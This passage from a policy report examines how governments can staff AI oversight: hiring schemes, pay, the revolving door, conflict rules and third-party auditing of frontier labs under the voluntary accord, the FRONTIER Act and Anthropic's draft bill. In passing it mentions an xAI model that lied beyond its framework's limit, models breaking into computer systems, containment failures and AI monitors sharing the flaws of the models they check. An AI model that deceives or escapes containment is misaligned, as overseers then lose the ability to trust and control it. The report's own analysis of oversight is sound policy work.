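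Trump's own scheme, the US Tech Force, is bigger. OPM announced it in December 2025, after the administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government. It aimed to hire 1,000 people on two-year terms, perhaps by the end of March. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported in May that ten had started work. By mid-November about 500 had started, according to Robles's *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) put that at roughly half the initial goal.

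Hiring 500 people in 11 months is quick for the American government, but it was delayed because agencies' personnel offices were unsure which hiring rules applied and were not used to choosing from a central list. There was no shortage of applicants, as more than 35,000 people had expressed interest in the first month.

The Tech Force adds less to AI oversight than its size suggests. It hires mainly early-career software and data engineers, and the Office of Personnel Management planned to have some of its recruits look for health insurance fraud. Tech Force recruits earn $150,000 to $200,000, while the Digital Corps started its Washington fellows on $86,000. A person familiar with the scheme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the experience usual at that grade, and that the effect on their colleagues' morale was unclear.

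### Experts on call

The America First Policy Institute also proposes a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year, about half of all working days. Congress has not created the reserve. Members would keep their lab salaries, so the scheme would avoid almost all of the pay gap, but they would also still have reasons to please their labs.

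Experts would have to commit less if the government called them up only in emergencies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* points out that the American government typically takes months to hire people, but days would matter in a crisis such as an AI-enabled attack on the power grid. It recommends a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already have security clearance, and "zero-hour" contracts, under which the government agrees terms in advance and pays only when it needs the work.

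Most of the preparation would have to happen before the emergency. An expert without clearance is of little use on the first day, and officials would need to know in advance which members had ties to which companies. If a lab's own model caused the crisis, the people who understood it best would be that lab's employees, who would be busy and have a stake in the findings. A reserve drawn from several labs and universities would cope better than one drawn from a single company. A reserve still could not replace permanent staff, because someone in government has to notice the emergency first.

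### Shared teams, levies and AI tools

Agencies can also share specialists, within a government or across borders. The Institute for Progress expects CAISSI to develop its biological and nuclear tests with departments that already have the expertise, which would let it hire fewer people. British and Australian testers will share findings and may exchange staff under a May 2026 agreement, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) names France, Germany and Canada as further partners.

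For a small country, this may be the only affordable way to have access to a biologist, a cybersecurity expert and a specialist in model behaviour. But a partner can withdraw, as AISI learned when the White House asked labs not to send it new models. Public bodies also recruit from one another. The EU AI Office hired Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, and at least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. These moves spread knowledge but don't increase the total number of public experts.

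An industry levy, like the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, would bring in new money. The $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI is about 0.12% of what Anthropic's contracts require it to pay in the year after September 2026. A levy would take time because legislators would have to pass it, and it would need a fixed formula to stop companies bargaining over how the regulator spends the money. The Institute for Progress supports a quicker but weaker alternative, a foundation through which companies and charities could fund projects at CAISI's parent institute. Donors could withdraw their support, as they could with Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Neither the levy nor the foundation would raise a pay ceiling or shorten a hiring process.

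AI tools can help a small team do more. Testers spend much of their time reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task honestly or failed because the question was faulty. If this takes 60% of a tester's week and an AI tool does nine-tenths of it, each test takes 46% as much staff time as before, so the same team can run about twice as many. AISI has also published Inspect, its software for running tests, so other governments don't have to write their own.

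AI tools can start helping as soon as an agency trusts them, but they may share the weaknesses of the models they check, as Anthropic's new monitor did. A regulator that rents its tools from a lab would also depend on that lab in a new way, which it could avoid by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so a regulator might not lose much capability by doing this. It would still need staff who could recognise a wrong answer.

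### What specialists want besides money

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offers "ample compute", access to several frontier models before their release, opportunities to publish, and freedom to follow a research idea without pressure to turn it into a product. A university could offer the freedom and the chance to publish, but rarely the compute or early model access. A lab can offer compute and early access to its own models, but usually not to its rivals'.

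These attractions depend on decisions that a personnel office does not control. AISI lost access to new models in September, and if that had lasted, it would have removed one of the main reasons to work there. Researchers at CAISI can no longer count on publishing their results. They have also seen the centre lose Collin Burns, the first of its two directors in 2026, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department replaced him while he was still completing the paperwork for the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had been asked to resign. A specialist considering leaving a secure job for the centre might reasonably worry more about this record than about the salary.

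Security clearance further limits whom agencies can hire. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and will sponsor visas, so its pool is far larger than the EU's citizenship rule allows. But mid-level clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who has just arrived from Canada could start on ordinary tests at once but might wait ten years to do the most secret work. Agencies can reduce the problem by keeping as much work as possible unclassified and starting clearance checks before they need the person.

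AISI has still lost some of its best-known people. Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, is no longer its chief scientist, and Yarin Gal is no longer its research director. Jade Leung gave up her full-time role as chief technology officer in September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair, so AISI kept some of her knowledge. The technical team grew from about 90 people in August 2025 to over 100 by June 2026, when the Civil Service's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for a new co-leader, put the total staff at about 200. Transformer had reported a total of around 250.

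### Does higher pay attract the wrong people?

At least for the jobs studied, two field experiments on related ideas do not support some officials' fear that high salaries would attract people who care about money and discourage those who want to serve the public.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, 2013) reports an experiment with a Mexican programme that was hiring development agents for poor communities. Each recruitment site advertised a randomly assigned wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted applicants who had higher IQ scores and better-paid previous jobs, and who were no less interested in public service. It also made people more likely to accept an offer. The researchers estimated that a 1% rise in pay increased the supply of recruits by about 2% (an elasticity of about 2).

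If that figure held for AI specialists, which nobody has tested, AISI could double its supply of recruits by raising pay about 41% (because 1.41 squared is about 2). Employing two hundred specialists at the raised salary of £205,000 would cost £41 million, compared with £72.5 million for a hundred at lab rates. However, the Mexican recruits did not have the option of an employer that paid five times as much as the government, so the same percentage rise might attract fewer extra recruits in London.

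*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) examines how a government's description of a job affects whom it recruits. Zambia was recruiting community health assistants in 48 districts. The advertisements emphasised career prospects in half of the districts, chosen at random, and service to the community in the other half. The job and the pay were the same. The career advertisements drew more able applicants, including some who cared less about helping others, but the people the selection panels hired were about as public-spirited as the recruits in the other districts. They visited 29% more households than those recruits, and malnutrition among young children in their areas fell by 25%.

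The Zambian experiment didn't vary pay, so it can't show what an agency would gain from higher salaries. It does suggest that an agency can advertise ambitious careers and rely on interviews to screen out people with the wrong motives. The Tech Force has adopted the first half of this approach. OPM's launch announcement promised training from technology companies, which are also meant to assure applicants that government experience will count when they leave. AISI's advertisements put public impact first, and it might lose little by saying more about where its former staff have gone.

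Health assistants in rural Zambia had few chances to do favours for a future employer, though. Career prospects are a riskier incentive when an employee's best next job is at a company they have been testing.

### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. AI regulators can hardly avoid it, because most people who have built or tested a frontier model learned to do so at a lab. Former lab staff know which tests are weak and what a company can leave out of a report. They may also have friends at their old lab, own shares in it, feel loyal to it or hope to go back.

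Evidence from other fields shows that the danger depends on the job. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied American patent examiners, many of whom later work for firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and extended much of this leniency to other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

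*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than the others. For example, they recovered more of investors' losses and were more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant. Winning in court can impress future employers. The study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers who went to firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC.

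In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster examined what happened after financial firms hired former regulators. The firms' risk fell in the following quarter, and the researchers found little evidence that the jobs were rewards for past favours. The firms seem to have wanted people who could help them manage risk and satisfy the rules. This is partly reassuring about the firms' motives for hiring, but the other two studies give more direct evidence of how officials behaved while still in government.

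The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different kinds of work. A patent examiner makes many separate judgements that few outsiders check, and the applicant wants approval. An SEC lawyer works in public against an opponent, so weak effort is easier to see and strong effort can impress future employers. A tester at AISI who gets past a model's safeguards is more like the SEC lawyer, because a lab would pay for skill at finding faults. An EU official who decides in private whether a lab's risk report is adequate is more like the patent examiner.

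Regulators can use this difference when they design jobs. They could publish more findings, give two people from different backgrounds responsibility for each private judgement, and sometimes have another team repeat a review without seeing the first result. These checks take staff time, but they don't rule out any job candidates.

### Recusal, share sales and cooling-off periods

An agency can also keep someone away from decisions about a particular company, which is called recusal. It works best for staff with narrow jobs in large teams. If 30 testers came in equal numbers from three labs, recusal would still leave 20 to examine each lab. If an agency's only two biologists both came from OpenAI, recusal would leave nobody to check OpenAI's biological tests.

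Recusal is also harder for leaders, as it was when Matt Clifford, chair of the British research agency ARIA, took a job at Anthropic. ARIA funds so much AI research that a chair who has to sit out every discussion of AI funding cannot do much of the work. According to the science minister's reply to Parliament (McDonald, 2026), officials learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, weeks before the public knew. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. He resigned as chair on 6 September, four days after the job was announced, but remained for a transition until 6 November. During the transition, ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on its use of the safeguards.

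The conflict of interest is more direct in the Tech Force. About 40 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, help with training and can supply managers on leave. In March the Justice Department approved a plan that lets those managers keep their deferred pay from the companies, which worried ethics experts, according to Nextgov/FCW. A patent examiner can only hope for a job at the firm whose application she is reading, but these managers already have jobs at the companies, and some are owed deferred pay. That may be acceptable for someone modernising a benefits system, but it would be a serious problem in anyone overseeing AI companies.

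Rules that require officials to sell their shares are well justified in AI. A tester who used to work at Anthropic and still holds its shares has reason to be lenient with Anthropic and harsh with OpenAI, so keeping her away from her former employer's models would not be enough. But the America First Policy Institute reports that the prospect of selling discourages people from joining. If she sells $2 million of shares and the price then doubles, she has given up $2 million, or ten years' pay at $200,000. American tax law helps a little by letting officials who must sell defer capital gains tax if they move the money into government bonds or diversified funds. The requirement is worth keeping for people who judge models or write rules for labs, even though it deters some recruits, but an engineer who maintains an agency's computers could reasonably keep her shares.

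A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave. It is proportionally most expensive for people who serve briefly. A researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a lab but earns $200,000 in government gives up $1.6 million over a two-year term. If she then had to spend a year outside the labs earning $200,000, she would lose another $800,000, raising the total cost by half. For someone who had served ten years, the same ban would add only a tenth. Long bans would therefore do the most damage to the secondments, fellowships and two-year appointments that governments now rely on.

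An agency could pay former staff while they are banned from joining a lab. If 20 of AISI's specialists left each year and each received six months' pay on an annual salary of £145,000, this would cost £1.45 million, about 2% of its budget. The payments would not make up for the lost lab salary, but few people would go without an income. A short ban still might not remove the motive that Tabakovic and Wollmann found, since a patent examiner can do a firm a favour now to get a job that starts next year.

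A regulator could forbid former staff from lobbying it for two years and from ever representing a lab in a case they had worked on, but leave them free to take research jobs at labs. This would deter fewer recruits than a total ban on working for labs. Labs value most testers for their technical skill, so few testers would turn down a government job because of limits on lobbying. A total ban makes more sense for the few senior officials who decide whether a lab may release a model, because a single favour from one of them could be worth more to a lab than years of their work.

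## Can outside auditors make up for what governments lack?

A government that cannot hire enough specialists could make labs pay for outside ones. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the company nor the state examines the company and reports its findings. Private auditors can offer salaries closer to the labs' than a civil service can, and they can hire faster. But a lab that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it. In other industries, this arrangement has often led inspectors to pass what they should have failed. The best-tested remedy relied on having someone else repeat the inspectors' measurements.

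### Private auditors and public rules

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that private companies do most of the regulating. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would design ways to meet it and apply for a licence. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

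Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn the public's wishes into technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies accountable to nobody. Under their proposal, officials would need to know enough to set goals and check whether they are met, but private regulators would work out the methods. Competition would reward the regulators that invent cheaper or better tests.

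The scheme works best when officials can measure the outcome, such as crashes per million miles. They cannot do this for catastrophes that have not happened yet. Even a careless lab can go a long time without a disaster, and its private regulator would then have a clean record too. Officials would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which requires the knowledge that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

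*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal to give auditors deep access to labs, describes a smaller role for private bodies. They would verify a lab's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would assess the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Auditors with that remit might have found that the labs' cybersecurity tests had open internet connections, which they would have missed by testing only a finished model.

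How much confidence an audit justifies depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. The proposal therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, so that it depends less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole organisation.
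- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the lab.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. Even at the leading labs, auditors would therefore be better at finding honest mistakes than at catching a lab that hid a test result.

The proposal makes only a brief case against relying entirely on governments, which is that they may lack the expertise, capacity and agility. The American testing centre, CAISI, is a good example of the first two problems. Private auditors would also keep their jobs if a president dismissed the centre's director. However, several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would have more work if governments adopted it. A new non-profit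 body would accredit and discipline the auditors, and the government would keep the important job of giving final approval to its standards.

### Three designs for American labs

By late 2026 Americans were debating three versions of this idea. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored mainly by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make audits compulsory. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

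| | Voluntary accord | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor** | The lab | The lab, from a list of licensed bodies | The lab, from registered evaluators |
| **Who pays** | The lab | The lab | The lab may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| **Access** | No legal right | Legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems | Evaluators assess models and company practices |
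| **Who can act on the findings** | The lab's managers and a board committee | The commerce secretary can suspend a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| **Status** | In force, with deadlines from 31 December 2026 | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | Not introduced, under revision |

### The voluntary accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord on AI development. They promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

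The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each company must have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to hold a meeting of its board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

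Each auditor will therefore start work up to a month before there are any standards to check. The standards are also internal, so the auditor may only confirm that a lab follows rules the lab wrote. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* emphasises controls that stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Those controls are a sensible response to the break-ins of 2026, but an auditor could check them thoroughly without testing whether a model helps people build biological weapons.

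The accord also doesn't define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) observes in *Schellman CEO*. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a firm could assess controls that it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so stricter rules might protect her from cheaper rivals. Another auditor openly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut, but neither auditor's interest in the rules makes them wrong about the gap.

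A lab that ignores its auditor breaks no law. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the lab's own board, and labs' boards have little record of overruling managers on safety. Still, the accord should put auditors into six companies within about three months, while Congress has passed nothing. A listed company could also be sued if it falsely told investors that an independent auditor had approved its controls.

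### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a compliance auditor would check every year whether a lab had followed its own safety framework. This would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", or verifier, to judge whether the framework was good enough. When xAI released a model that lied more often than the 50% limit in its framework, a compliance auditor should have noticed the breach, and a verifier could have objected earlier that the limit was too lax.

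A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that an earlier draft gave this job to the director of the Commerce Department's testing centre. An applicant would have to submit its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the lab had failed to fix it.

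A lab would have to give verifiers prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a verifier's report would have to describe any important limit on its access. Verifiers would report at least every six months to the under secretary and the lab at the same time, so a lab could not hide an unfavourable report. If a verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days.

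A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Defying an order could cost a lab up to $10 million a day for each violation. The usual maximum for breaking the audit rules would be $1 million a day, about 0.5% of what Anthropic's contracts require it to pay on an average day.

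The bill's standard for an acceptable model is much harder to apply than its deadlines. A lab's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of disaster were below 2%. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the verdict would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement, and the lab could hire a different verifier next time.

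The bill does less about that dependence than about access. It bars compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the lab and bars labs from tying the auditors' fees to the result. For verifiers, it leaves the rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the under secretary. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would accept work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad makes losing their licence the main penalty they face for careless work.

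Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods and that the government can remove verifiers whose work fails.

Opponents mostly object that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. This would affect frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that the federal proposal borrowed its main idea from Illinois, whose bill already required third-party audits. When the June draft appeared, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that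 overriding the states would be a "generational mistake". The bill would still let state attorneys general receive the reports and sue labs that break the federal rules.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new wording on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Committee approval would not guarantee a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House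 floor by 17 September. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill that would also let the government block a model. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), they disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts.

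Audits would also start slowly. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest labs would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If everyone used the time allowed, the first assessment might begin more than 18 months after the president signed the bill, which is a long time given how quickly labs now release models.

### Anthropic's draft bill

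Anthropic's draft bill also requires outside evaluation. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The bill differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who may evaluate a model and who may stop one. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own case, independent of any evaluator's findings. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. These details come from *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

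Critics accused Anthropic of putting itself first. Hashim wrote that the draft reads like business interests winning out over safety concerns. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but does not mention the harm from failing to block it. He also thought the draft would make court orders against models harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes frontier AI audits, objected that a law overriding the states should at least let federal rules change with the technology.

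Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research, so it was not simply an attempt to avoid regulation.

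Anthropic has a reason other than profit to want a judge involved, because its dispute with the Pentagon gives it grounds to fear a hostile official with the power to suspend models. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. But the FRONTIER Act already offers some protection against a hostile official. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and justify it at an expedited hearing, and the lab could appeal to a federal court.

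Fear of hostile officials also does little to explain why evaluators should certify themselves. Under Clark's own proposal with Hadfield, the government would license private regulators and withdraw licences from those that failed. Anthropic's revision should be better evidence of its motives than the leak was. If the company wants protection only from arbitrary orders, it can restore licensing and keep the court.

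### When companies pay their own inspectors

The best evidence on how to fix paid auditing comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

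In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' honesty, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. The remaining factories hired their own auditors as before.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using different auditors. Factories in the reformed group then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst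 polluters.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each contributed. An AI auditor's job is also harder, because no instrument can measure how likely a model is to cause a disaster. But many claims in a lab's safety report are factual and easier to verify. A second team can check whether a test environment was sealed, whether staff finished a test, and whether a safeguard still holds after six hours of attempts to get past it.

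Competition between inspectors can make them more lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and garages competed for them by passing more cars. The state licensed these garages, but licensing alone did not keep them strict.

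Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings where a third agency, Fitch, had gained more of the market. Their ratings there also became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

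This result is less secure than the Gujarat one, because Fitch did not enter industries at random. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) re-examined it and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings once they accounted for hidden differences between industries. The New York study also shows only a correlation, though in a very large sample. Together with the Gujarat result, these studies still give good reason to doubt Fathom's hope that competition alone will raise standards. Verifiers compete for the labs' business, and a lab may prefer a quick approval to a better test.

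Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. After the collapse of Enron, which had also paid its auditor millions in consulting fees, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect firms that audit listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this board as its model. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect accounting firms in their countries, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

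None of the three American designs assigns auditors at random or pays them centrally, as Gujarat's did. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Gujarat's rechecks, because it would let the under secretary order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding. The accord and Anthropic's draft seem to rely mainly on the auditor's integrity and reputation.

Congress could move the FRONTIER Act closer to the Gujarat system without redesigning it. Labs could pay a levy into a common fund, and the under secretary could assign each lab a verifier for a fixed term. Random assignment may be impractical with a handful of labs and perhaps fewer verifiers, since a lab might get a verifier that has no biologist. Officials could instead match verifiers to labs by skill, as long as the labs had no veto. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for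 standard contracts that would stop labs from shopping for a friendly auditor.

### What a government must still be able to do

Government rechecks deter false reports only if the officials doing them are skilled enough to spot false findings. Suppose a verifier would earn another $25 million from a lab by approving a weak safeguard, and the verifier's licence is worth $200 million. If the government revokes the licence whenever it catches a false finding, the verifier does better by being honest once the chance of being caught exceeds 12.5%. Officials who spot every false finding they recheck would need to recheck more than one in eight findings. If they spot only half, they would need to recheck more than one in four. If they can spot none, even rechecking every finding would not deter the verifier.

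The threat of losing a licence is also weaker if there are few verifiers. When Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, four large accounting firms were left to audit the world's biggest companies. If only two verifiers could assess a frontier lab, officials would hesitate to revoke either one's licence.

Rechecking audits takes far fewer people than doing them. If six labs each receive two reports a year, officials might repeat the main tests behind four of the twelve. With five specialists working for two months on each, that is 40 person-months, or fewer than four full-time jobs for a year. But the government would need experts in biology, cybersecurity, model behaviour and the protection of model weights, with at least two in each field so that one could step aside over a conflict of interest. Others would have to examine licence applications, read incident reports and prepare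 emergency orders.

A team of about 30 specialists looks like a realistic minimum, and CAISSI's whole budget would not quite cover it. The FRONTIER Act's fees from labs would cover only the cost of keeping a register of developers, so Congress would have to fund the rest. The government would also compete for these specialists with the verifiers, which could pay more. Britain already has such a team in AISI, but AISI lacks the legal right of access that American verifiers would have.

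Setting standards takes skill too. Before licensing a verifier, the under secretary would have to determine that every part of its plan was adequate, including how it would keep up with new models. An official who could not judge the plan would have to accept it on trust or copy what the industry already does, as American offshore oil regulators did with many of their technical standards.

Experienced officials are also good at choosing which sites to inspect. In a second Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues had the regulator double its inspections at some factories, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that inspections the officials chose themselves cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials had a good idea of which factories were the worst.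 An AI regulator could make some of its rechecks random, so that any verifier might be rechecked, and let experienced staff choose the rest.

Acting on a verifier's report may be the hardest part. If a verifier warned of an imminent catastrophe, the commerce secretary would have to decide whether to halt a product worth billions of dollars, then defend the order at a hearing against the lab's own scientists. The verifier could supply evidence, but the lab would dispute the verifier's methods, and another verifier might disagree. Without experts of her own, the secretary might be unable to piece the evidence together, as the Federal Aviation Administration was with the 737 MAX's software. She would have to suspend the model on a contractor's word or let it run because she could not tell who was right.
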